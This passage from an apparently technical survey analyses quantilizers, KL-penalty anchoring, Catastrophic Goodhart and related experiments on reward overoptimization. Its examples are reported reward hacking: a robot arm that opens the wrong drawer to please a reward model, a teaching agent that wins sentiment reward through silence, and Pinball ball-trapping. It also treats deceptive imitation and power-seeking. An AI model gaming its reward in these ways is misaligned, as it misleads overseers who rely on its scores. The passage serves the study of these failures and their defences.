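Even a small u can make the last term large enough to eliminate the guarantee. With q = 0.1, m = 0.015 and u = 0, the guarantee in the running example is 0.89. If the grader might understate answers by 0.1, its stated margin, the guarantee falls to −0.01. This happens because understatements and overstatements cancel in an average. If the ordinary answers were all slightly better than their scores, the average could still be 0.015 with a much larger overstatement at the top. Counting only the overstatements when estimating m removes the last term, but may make m larger.

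When the score can understate an action's true value only by a limited amount but can overstate it by any amount, then by Carey's version of Taylor's theorem, no policy has a better worst case than the quantilizer with the same maximum likelihood ratio. A policy that ever gives a response the reference policy never gives has no worst-case guarantee. This rules out the common compromise of picking the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to human demonstrations. If the possible actions form a continuum, any single action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so its hidden cost could be arbitrarily large.

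The conclusion changes if the grader never overstates by more than b but might understate by any amount. A pure maximizer is then guaranteed its highest score minus b, and a copy of the reference policy is guaranteed the reference policy's average score minus m. Carey proves that no policy has a better guarantee than the better of these two. In the running example, copying guarantees 0.43. Maximizing would be safer if b were 4.5, because it would guarantee 0.5, but with the actual overstatement of 15 it would guarantee only −10. A quantilizer does badly in this setting because the reference policy's average quality might depend on a few excellent answers with low scores, which a quantilizer discards.

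If there is no limit in either direction, only copying the reference policy has any guarantee.

Which case applies depends on the task. *When to use quantilization*, a companion essay by Carey, gives the intuition for trusting demonstrations: a teacher may forget to mention some failures in the reward, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make. For a general, autonomous task, Carey expects no limit on the unseen harms or benefits, because an ordinary action can have enormous consequences long afterwards. Quantilizing might preserve the harmful consequences of human behaviour while losing the benefits that used to balance them. A narrower task is suitable if doing moderately better than a human is enough and everything important appears in either the reward or the demonstrations. The quantilizer must also not make large unseen benefits rarer, and higher scores must bring enough improvement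 to justify departing from the demonstrations.

### Mountain Car, Hopper and Video Pinball

Carey also tested quantilizers on modified versions of three standard simulated tasks, giving the agents a proxy reward that differed from the measure of success.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | −1 per step until the car finishes | Stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't finish |
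| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Duration plus forward distance | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to imitate the ones kept. q ranged from 0.5 to 0.01, with five random seeds. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

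The maximizer earned a high proxy reward but a low true reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it each time. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore true for the maximizers but too generous for imitation.

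The Video Pinball result is the most surprising, because it was the only task with a theoretical guarantee for quantilizers. The guarantee applied because the penalty could only lower the true reward below the game score. But a guarantee about the worst case doesn't predict which method will do best in a particular game. The networks also only approximated the quantilizers in the theorems. With q = 0.01, the top fraction of the data contains about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only 4 in Video Pinball, and that small sample may explain part of the difference.

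### Choosing at random among high-scoring states

Everitt and colleagues applied the same idea to the corrupted reward channel. Their *quantilising agent* needs no demonstrations. It explores until it has seen the observed reward of every state, then moves to a randomly chosen state whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there.

Keep the earlier assumptions, with at most k of n states corrupt. The assumption that high rewards are common means, precisely, that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have a reward above δ, for every δ. The agent then has at least (1 − δ)n states to choose from, of which at most k are corrupt. The others really are worth δ or more, so the agent's average true reward in the long run is at least

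δ × (1 − k/((1 − δ)n)).

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(k/n), which guarantees an average true reward of at least (1 − √(k/n))² per step. If two of 100 states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.86 and the agent earns at least 0.74 per step. Its regret is at most 0.26, while the two agents in the previous section could have a regret of 0.99 here. In a small gridworld with corrupt tiles, the quantilizing agent earned more true reward than a standard learning agent that maximized observed reward.

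Choosing uniformly works here because, among the high-reward states, those with accurate rewards vastly outnumber those with corrupt ones. Uniform sampling would be useless for language because nearly every string of characters is gibberish, so a language model quantilizer needs a reference policy that we have reason to trust.

### Finding a distribution worth trusting

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a critical essay on an AI safety forum, considers an obvious candidate for the trusted distribution, a language model trained on human writing and prompted to act as a good person doing the task. The model might instead imitate someone who only claims to be good. Prompting for an unusually capable person gives better results but also makes harmful plans more likely to work. A small q makes this worse because the quantilizer favours rare, high-scoring outputs, some of which might come from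 the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a brilliant scientist. The essay concludes that the more powerful a quantilizer becomes relative to the underlying model, the more dangerous it is.

One commenter replied that the essay makes the wrong comparison. A quantilizer is supposed to be safer than a system that doesn't imitate people at all, not safer than the model it samples from. The commenter also conceded the main point, that the biggest vulnerability is a training distribution that wasn't safe in the first place.

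A good imitation of a trusted person may also be less trustworthy than the person. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* argues that a KL penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent when the reference policy is a learned prediction of a trusted policy. The quantilizer's cap has a similar weakness, because it limits departures from the model rather than from the people it imitates. Suppose the trusted writers in the running example gave faulty answers 0.1% of the time, but an imperfect model of them did so 1% of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer would then give faulty answers 10% of the time, and its true reward would fall from 0.89 to −0.1.

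### Many small steps

The cap applies to each choice separately, so if a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes six choices in a row, the combined sequence can be a million times more likely than under the reference policy. Quantilizing a whole sequence as a single choice gives a tighter limit. For two choices with q = 1/8, it allows a likelihood ratio of only 8, compared with 64 when each choice is quantilized separately. A language model that quantilized one word at a time would soon lose any useful guarantee, so the rule has to apply to whole responses, or to the whole run of an agent that takes many actions.

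Repetition does no special harm if the total cost is just the sum of the costs of individual actions, since that total is still at most 1/q times the reference policy's. Repetition is dangerous when the cost depends on a combination of actions. Taylor gives the example of a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute. Under the reference policy, each choice has a probability of 50%, so no single choice can become more than twice as likely. But suppose another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the resulting file as a program. A harmless-looking series of trades could then encode dangerous software.

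Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, has proposed two ways of dealing with this. The first assumes that the hidden cost belongs to individual states and adds up over time. Limiting how much more often the new policy visits each state than the trusted policy does is then enough, and Kosoy shows that an algorithm can find the best such policy in polynomial time. The assumption does not hold for the trading program unless each state includes the whole record of past trades.

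Kosoy also proposes an assistant that shares a user's controls. The user reports how likely the task is to succeed or fail, and when, if the user carries on alone. The assistant then quantilizes over a *short* manoeuvre, using the user's own behaviour as the reference policy and ranking the options by the report the user would give at the end. The assistant might manipulate the user into an optimistic report, so Kosoy counts manipulation as failure. If the user correctly puts the chance of failure in the near future at 0.1%, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most a 1% chance of causing such a failure. After the manoeuvre, the user gives a new report, which becomes the starting point for the next manoeuvre.

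This makes the risks add instead of multiply, so ten such manoeuvres carry a total risk of at most about 10%. Kosoy offers the scheme only as a proof that such an assistant is feasible, and notes that better strategies may exist. The scheme depends on the user being fairly accurate, at least about close dangers.

### Short outputs and the pursuit of power

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a short output. Given a fixed list of random strategies, one can specify a strategy from the top fraction q by its position in the list, which takes about log₂(1/q) bits. A maximizer allowed that many bits, plus a constant, therefore does at least as well as the quantilizer. Under some further assumptions, the reverse is also true. One critic dismissed quantilizers on these grounds because MIRI researchers had already judged limiting an AI's output an unsatisfactory way to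 control it.

The equivalence is a useful measure of how much optimization q allows. A q of 0.1 corresponds to about 3.3 bits, and ten bits are enough to single out the faulty answer in the running example. But the reverse direction assumes that strategies with short descriptions are common in the distribution, as they would be if it consisted of random computer programs. The assumption fails for human behaviour, where a plan to seize a data centre may take only a few words to describe but be so rare that a quantilizer would almost never choose it.

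*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises a related worry by showing that maximizers aren't the only decision-makers that tend to seek power, which here means keeping many future options open. In its simplest example, Pac-Man can turn left and die, or turn right and reach either a cherry or an apple. For every reward function that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's reward with that of either fruit gives two others that make a fruit best. If a decision rule's choice changes to match such swaps, it will choose survival under most reward functions.

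A quantilizer that starts from equal probabilities for the three outcomes, with q = 1/3, behaves like a maximizer, so the result applies to it. If the reference policy instead chose death 98% of the time and each fruit 1% of the time, then with q = 0.5 the combined probability of the two fruits could never exceed 4%, however the designers arranged the rewards. Swapping the outcomes' rewards would no longer swap their probabilities, and the argument would fail. The same cap addresses the concern that an agent content with "good enough" might build a maximizer to do its work. If the reference policy delegates this way once in a million cases, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The reference policy is again the weak point, because people seek power and a faithful imitation of them would too.

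### The cost of sampling, and training instead

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But the basic version is simple to build with a language model. Participants in the discussion of *Explained simply quantilizers* explain that designers can sample many responses, use a reward model to estimate the cutoff, and then keep sampling until a response exceeds it. Best-of-n, covered in a later section, is a simpler approximation.

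Quantilizers can require a lot of computing power, because finding one response above the cutoff takes about 1/q samples on average. With q = 0.001, that is 1,000 samples for ten bits of selection, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that a larger model with more training would probably be a better use of the computing power. One participant in the other discussion thought that building a quantilizer from a language model shouldn't be hard, but expected it to perform too poorly to be worth using. For a task that runs over many steps, each sample would be a complete attempt, and attempts that act on the real world can't simply be discarded.

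Training a policy to behave like a quantilizer would avoid this extra computation at the time of use. But the guarantee covers every possible hidden cost, which no training signal can measure. One proposal is to train an opposing network to find the cost function most damaging to the policy. The guarantee would then cover only costs that the opposing network can learn to represent. A simpler option is to collect a quantilizer's outputs and train a new model to imitate them, as Carey did on a small scale, but then nothing enforces the cap exactly.

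*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) comes close to a standard training method. It replaces a response's score with its rank among the reference policy's outputs, a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter β controls how strongly training favours high ranks. With β = 0.1, only the top 23% of responses become more likely, and with β = 0.01 only the top 5%. Because ranks can't exceed 1, the most that the ideal trained policy can multiply a response's probability under the reference policy is almost exactly 1/β when β is small. An enormous false score therefore raises a response's probability no more than ranking first would.

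The cutoff is gradual, so some ordinary answers remain. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and ties broken at random, the ideal policy would give faulty answers just under 1% of the time and earn about 0.80, compared with 0.89 for the 0.1-quantilizer. The cap applies to this ideal policy, which is the training target, but a real network may not match it and so may exceed the cap.

### Aiming for a target score

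Aspiration-based agents avoid maximization in another way. The designers set a target or range for the expected reward, and the agent looks for any policy that meets it. The designers can then use other criteria, such as low variability or little disturbance to the environment, to choose among those policies.

Unlike a quantilizer, such an agent depends on the size of the scores. Suppose the target in the running example is an average score of 1. Always giving a good answer meets the target and earns a true reward of 1. Giving faulty answers about 15% of the time and ordinary ones otherwise also meets the target, but earns a true reward of about −1.2. The target alone doesn't favour either policy. A criterion that also penalized departures from the reference policy could favour always giving good answers, but then the safety would again come from the reference policy.

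## Anchoring to a reference policy with a KL penalty

A quantilizer caps how much more often the policy can give a response than the reference policy does. The KL penalty, the usual method in language model training, has no such cap.

### The objective and its solution

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy with the highest value of

average score − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

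where β is the price of moving away. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response, while the algorithm charges the penalty at every token. The charge is β times the difference between the token's log-probability under the new policy and under the reference policy. Added up over each response and averaged over the policy's responses, these differences give the KL divergence.

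The best policy has an exact formula. Write P(y) for the probability of response y under the reference policy and s(y) for its score. Then the solution is

P\*(y) = P(y) × exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(s/β) under the reference policy, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange: s(y) = β log(P\*(y)/P(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the score turns the objective, for any policy π, into

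β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from P\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals P\*, so P\* is the only optimal policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses this identity and calls the solution an exponential tilt of the reference policy.

The formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under that policy keeps zero probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. This rules out very little in practice, because language models give almost every string some tiny probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that a rare response with a high reward can become frequent even under a strong penalty.

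Since a score is the true reward plus the overstatement, the multiplier splits in two:

exp(score/β) = exp(true reward/β) × exp(overstatement/β).

The weight on an answer therefore grows exponentially with the grader's overstatement. If two answers have equal true worth and the reference policy gives them equally often, but the grader overstates one of them by 15, then with β = 1 the ideal policy gives the overstated answer about 3.3 million times as often as the other. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyses the same exponential weighting in an economic model, where it improves welfare when the reward is stable and matches true quality, but can amplify the error when the reward doesn't match.

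### How the running example fares

Here are the ideal policies for several values of β. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.

| β | Good answers | Faulty answers | Average score | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 20% | 0.1% | 0.44 | 0 | 0.430 |
| 8 | 21% | 0.18% | 0.46 | 0.0009 | 0.432 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.96% | 0.53 | 0.024 | 0.38 |
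| 1 | 31% | 8.4% | 0.91 | 0.34 | −0.35 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 88% | 4.49 | 5.8 | −8.75 |

The best β is about 8, and it improves on the reference policy by only 0.002. Below about 4.5, the policy does worse than the reference. No β gives a useful improvement, because good answers score only 0.7 points above ordinary ones, while faulty answers score 4 points above good ones. A β of 0.7 multiplies the odds of a good answer over an ordinary one by e, or about 2.7, but it also multiplies the odds of a faulty answer over a good one by about 300.

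The 0.1-quantilizer earned 0.89 on the same table. At β = 2, the penalized policy gives faulty answers about as often as the quantilizer, but only 26% of its answers are good, compared with 99% of the quantilizer's. The quantilizer is also much further from the reference policy, with a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 1, the penalized policy has moved only 0.34 nats and already earns less than zero. Total KL divergence is a poor measure of safety when the objective shifts probability toward whichever responses score highest.

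How well a KL-penalized policy performs depends on how much the reward signal overstates the value of faulty answers. With the original score of 5, the policy gives almost nothing but faulty answers at β = 0.2. If they scored 1.01 instead, it would earn 0.87 at the same β and 0.94 at about β = 0.09, which is nearly as good as the best quantilizer. The quantilizer would behave as before, because the faulty answers would still rank first.

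The grader's stated margin of ±0.1 doesn't help either. Replacing each score with the bottom of its interval (4.9, 0.9 and 0.2), as a cautious designer might, subtracts 0.1 from every score. This multiplies every weight and Z by the same factor, so the policy doesn't change.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

A reward model's score often has no fixed maximum, so its errors can be arbitrarily large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that what a KL penalty can guarantee in this case depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while a distribution in which the probability of exceeding x falls as 1/x³ is heavy-tailed.

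Raising a rare event from probability p to a larger but still small probability a costs a KL divergence of about

a × log(a/p).

The KL divergence needed to make an event more likely depends on the event's rarity only through a logarithm, so very rare events take less divergence to promote than one might expect. Kwa and colleagues use this by choosing a high threshold t, raising the total probability of scores above t to c/t, and otherwise leaving the reference policy's behaviour alone. The average score then rises by about c or more, because the policy scores above t in a fraction c/t of cases.

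With the 1/x³ tail, c = 10 and a threshold of 1,000, the reference policy exceeds the threshold once in a billion responses and the new policy does so 1% of the time. The average score rises by at least 10, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. If the threshold is a million instead, the new policy exceeds it once in 100,000 responses, the average score still rises by at least 10, and the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. Raising the threshold further brings the divergence as close to zero as one likes, and the same is true if c is a billion instead of 10.

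Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average under the reference policy, a policy can raise that average without limit while keeping its KL divergence near zero. They extend the proof to language models, where each step only adds a token and the score depends only on the finished text. If the true reward is light-tailed under the reference policy, a KL divergence near zero also keeps its average near the reference policy's. The proxy reward can therefore rise without limit while the true reward barely changes, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

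This failure is milder than the running example in one respect, though its name sounds worse, because the true reward merely fails to improve. But it would be hard to notice, since someone reading a thousand responses from the policy with the threshold of a million would most likely see only ordinary text.

The formula for the ideal policy also breaks down in this case. Under a heavy-tailed score, Z is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy and no price high enough to create one. (The quantilizer's cap on the likelihood ratio blocks the construction, which in the first numerical case multiplies a probability by ten million.)

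The trick fails with light tails. If the probability of exceeding x fell as e^(−x), raising the chance of exceeding 1,000 to 1% would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and higher thresholds would require no less. Kwa and colleagues prove that under light tails, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average score, and any gain over the reference policy goes to zero as the divergence does.

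The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies with excellent objective values exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about a common variant in which developers adjust β during training to hold the divergence at a target. If a policy can vary the quality of its ordinary responses and the frequency and severity of its hacks, it can raise the score without raising the divergence only by making the hacks more severe and giving up either frequency or quality. Once most of the average score comes from hacks, the policy loses less by giving up quality.

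A bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but bounding has a drawback when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipping the agent's rewards would remove any incentive to take huge gains and losses into account.

### What light tails do and don't guarantee

Optimizing harder can also provably improve the true reward. Suppose the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. Then the ideal policy's average true reward grows without limit as β shrinks toward zero, even if the error is large.

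The result depends mostly on the assumption that the error is independent of the true reward. The running example has only three scores, so its error is bounded and its tail could not be lighter, yet the policy at β = 0.5 earns −8.75. Its error is far from independent, because all of the overstatement falls on the worst answers. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice.

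They also show that an obvious weaker assumption isn't enough. Let the true reward follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the grader be perfect except on middling answers, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. This grader has no bias at any level of quality. But a score of 10 could come from an answer that really is ten standard deviations above average, or from a middling answer with an error of about five standard deviations, and the second is vastly more common. Selecting for higher scores therefore fills the top with middling answers. (The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0. Direct calculation puts it at 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, but in either case it stops growing.)

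Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, to see which kind of tail their scores have. They looked at both models' scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and at Starling's scores for 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The other two distributions looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed.

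Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points on average. That is a very small gain for so much divergence, unlike in the theorem's construction.

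This result is reassuring, but it covers only two small reward models on texts of limited length. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. It also measured the tail of the score rather than the tail of the error, though a light-tailed score with a heavy-tailed error would be unusual. The result is also hard to reconcile with the overoptimization curve in the first section. If reward models have light tails, and light tails with independent errors prevent overoptimization, Gao and colleagues' policies shouldn't have got worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality, because whatever makes a response score too highly also tends to make it bad.

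### Predicting which failures will grow

The formula for the ideal policy can also serve as a forecast. Consider a weak tilt, where β is very large. As 1/β increases from zero, the logarithm of a group's probability changes at a rate equal to

the group's average score − the policy's overall average score.

In the running example the rates are 0.56 for good answers, −0.14 for ordinary ones and 4.56 for faulty ones. Good and faulty answers both become more common, and ordinary ones become less common.

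Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in robots in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from camera images. The arm sometimes opened the upper drawer instead, and they compared how these wrong-object failures changed under different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-object failures |
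|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's own record of task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 points | +1.9 points |

Before training, the arm succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14.1% of the time. A developer watching only the success rate would have been pleased with Robometer. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure was a wrong drawer. The overall figure looked good because most failures were attempts that achieved very little.

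Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts together. These scores are stated probabilities of success, so an average of 0.61 for attempts that had all failed is a confident error. The averages explain the result because the wrong drawer only had to score above the overall average, not above the right drawer.

Comparing a failure with the average of all attempts isn't always right. In a second task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube, and the initial policy chose between two cubes by their position. Stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target, so Luo and colleagues compared those two scores directly. Before training, they predicted the results for three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement where they expected trouble, and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

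Luo and colleagues forecast the direction correctly in all nine studies with full training, and they made seven of those forecasts beforehand. A stricter test used a simpler policy that chooses among 24 fixed noise sequences. For this policy, the formula is exact on the drawer task apart from estimation error. Across 26 settings, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89. Luo and colleagues chose β for each setting to match the reward gain reached in training, so the formula predicted the mixture of outcomes but not how far training would go.

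Under strong optimization, the top of the score range matters more than the average. In two of these runs, the policy concentrated on the highest-scoring sequences, wrong-object failures came to dominate, and successes fell. Gao and colleagues' falling curve and the hidden failure in the drawer task would then be two stages of the same process.

A stronger KL penalty only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures, because under Robometer these failures increased with KL distance at every checkpoint. Luo and colleagues reduced these failures by changing the reward. After each attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its starting place in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those, so opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. On a physical arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2%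 after ordinary Robometer training and 8.3% before any training.

The forecast needs between 120 and 512 labelled attempts by the initial policy, while one training run takes 5,040. The labels are audits in Moya and colleagues' sense, and somebody has to know which failure to label. In the running example, where one in 1,000 answers is faulty, a sample of 512 would contain no faulty answers about 60% of the time.

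### When the reference policy is itself a guess

A model of trusted people can be less trustworthy than the people themselves (see the section on quantilizers). *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen et al., 2024) shows why this difference matters.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Training a model to imitate people minimizes the divergence of the people from the model, which penalizes the model for giving too little probability to things people do but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. That error adds only 0.01 nats to the imitator's training loss. A new policy that takes the action half the time diverges from the imitator by about 1.6 nats, which a KL penalty may well allow, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

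Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem persists even with an ideal imitator. A Bayesian imitator averages over many hypotheses about the person it imitates, weighting each by its prior probability and by how well it has predicted so far. One hypothesis might be that the person always behaves normally, and another that the person behaves normally until some event that has never happened, then does whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both have made identical predictions so far, so no amount of past data can distinguish them.

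Only its lower prior makes the second hypothesis less likely than the first. Cohen and colleagues analyse an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, in which each hypothesis is a computer program and every extra bit of length halves its prior weight. If the switch takes 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives the second hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of the normal one. Even so, adopting the switched behaviour adds only about 14 nats, once, to an agent's KL divergence from the imitator.

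Their main theorem generalizes this. For any unprecedented event and any level of reward below the maximum, there is a policy that reaches that level after the event and whose total KL divergence from the imitator is below a certain bound. The bound depends only on a small constant and the lengths of the shortest programs for the reward function, for the event, and for a number that combines the target reward with the imitator's past predictions. It does not depend on how safely the imitator's human demonstrators acted or on the length of the agent's future.

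More training data helps only because, as simple events occur, those that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. But the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is alarming only if nearly maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent can get it by taking control of its own reward. The theorem also assumes an imitator that no computer can run. Actual language models aren't explicitly Bayesian, and one can reasonably doubt that they assign probability to such elaborate switches.

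### The silent teacher

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent against Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier rewarded the agent for how positive each student reply was. Student sentiment is a plausible proxy for good teaching as long as the teacher talks like a teacher.

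A fixed KL penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was too strong for it to learn anything. The researchers therefore imposed a stricter constraint than the usual penalty, building the policy so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

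The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the classifier rated the empty reply as neutral and gave half the maximum reward, and short turns let more of them fit into the episode. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent used most of it on the first few empty lines. Mixtral then assigned a high probability to further empty lines, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which used some of the budget once and fit more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, the agent moved toward the same behavior but couldn't bring about silence as reliably.

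GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, rated unmodified Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always behave in a way that Mixtral does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one human teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats from human behaviour. When they made episodes longer without raising the budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often, although the divergence per token had fallen. A developer who monitors the per-token figure could miss this, so the total is the better number to monitor.

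The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a language model doesn't readily rule out simple patterns, and that reinforcement learning can find and exploit them. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour tends to be simple, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The result was bad teaching, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is not a catastrophe. They discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its agent had not learned to earn much reward, so the reported outcome describes only successful optimization.

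### A pessimistic imitator

The proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about the trusted person that still has enough posterior weight, and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them assigns. Suppose two hypotheses remain in the running example. Under the first, the person gives 20% good answers, 80% ordinary and none faulty, and under the second, 30%, 69% and 1%. The imitator then gives 20%, 69% and 0%. These add up to 89%, and in the remaining 11% of cases it asks a person for help.

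If the correct hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any policy then diverges from the imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so a KL budget measured against the imitator is at least as strict as the same budget measured against the person. Designers can keep the correct hypothesis in the set forever with any probability below 1 they choose, by setting the cutoff low enough for that hypothesis's prior weight. A lower cutoff keeps more hypotheses, so the imitator asks for help more often, but an earlier theorem by Cohen and colleagues implies that the probability of asking goes to zero over time.

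Nobody knows how to compute or even approximate such an imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues have not tested one. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start, but hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, because the models could share a blind spot. They also expect the rule to limit how far an agent can surpass people.

Using an imitation of trusted people as the reference policy would solve only part of the problem. If those people never give faulty answers, the agent can't either, however highly the grader scores such answers. But if they give one in every 1,000 tries, a perfect imitation of them is the same as the original reference policy, and the tilt at β = 1 still takes the true reward to −0.35.

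A learned reference policy can also be confidently wrong, and the KL penalty then pulls the agent toward the policy's mistake. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied neural networks trained to imitate expert control of simulated robots. The networks should have been least certain in situations far from the demonstrations, but their predicted variance there collapsed toward zero. The KL penalty then became very large for any action other than the network's own poor guess, which made training slow and unstable. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

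### Whether developers still use the penalty

Developers now differ on whether to use a KL penalty when training on automatically checkable tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a technical report on an open-weight model from late 2025, still includes a KL penalty toward a reference policy in the training objective. The developers combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in one stage of reinforcement learning, using rule-based rewards for the first two and a language model to judge general tasks. One report can't establish what other leading developers do.

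Some researchers leave the penalty out. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, lists a KL coefficient of 0.0. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works from 2025 that improved performance without KL regularization. Saving compute may be another motive, though the evidence is indirect. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the reference model has to process every sampled response in full, which can take a lot of compute at scale.

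With or without a KL penalty, algorithms such as GRPO clip how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability. Clipping compares the policy with its own recent version, so many clipped updates can still take it far from where it began.

In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL penalty made GRPO collapse when reward came only at the end of a task, and errors increased during training. The penalty (β = 0.04) kept the policy close to the snapshot that generated the latest data, because the models were trained from scratch and had no trusted reference. This result supports using the penalty to stabilize training, but it is little evidence about whether the penalty prevents reward hacking.

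An algorithm may not enforce the KL penalty written in its objective, because it estimates the divergence from samples. A popular estimator, K3, computes r − log r − 1 for each token, where r is the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The average of K3 is correct for samples from the current policy, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that its gradient, which is used to update the policy, is biased. The error is worst for tokens that the current policy produces much less often than the reference policy does. DeepSeek corrected the estimator and reports that this helped training converge stably.

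When a verifier gives a reward of either 0 or 1, the tilt multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, so the ideal policy keeps correct answers and hacks in the same proportion as the reference policy. If a verifier in the running example accepted good and faulty answers and rejected ordinary ones, the ideal policy at a very small β would give faulty answers 0.5% of the time and earn about 0.945, the same as the quantilizer with q = 0.2. Without a penalty, every policy that always passes scores equally well on the objective, including one that only hacks. Even a small penalty breaks this tie in favour of the reference policy's mixture, although a real training run may not reach the ideal policy.

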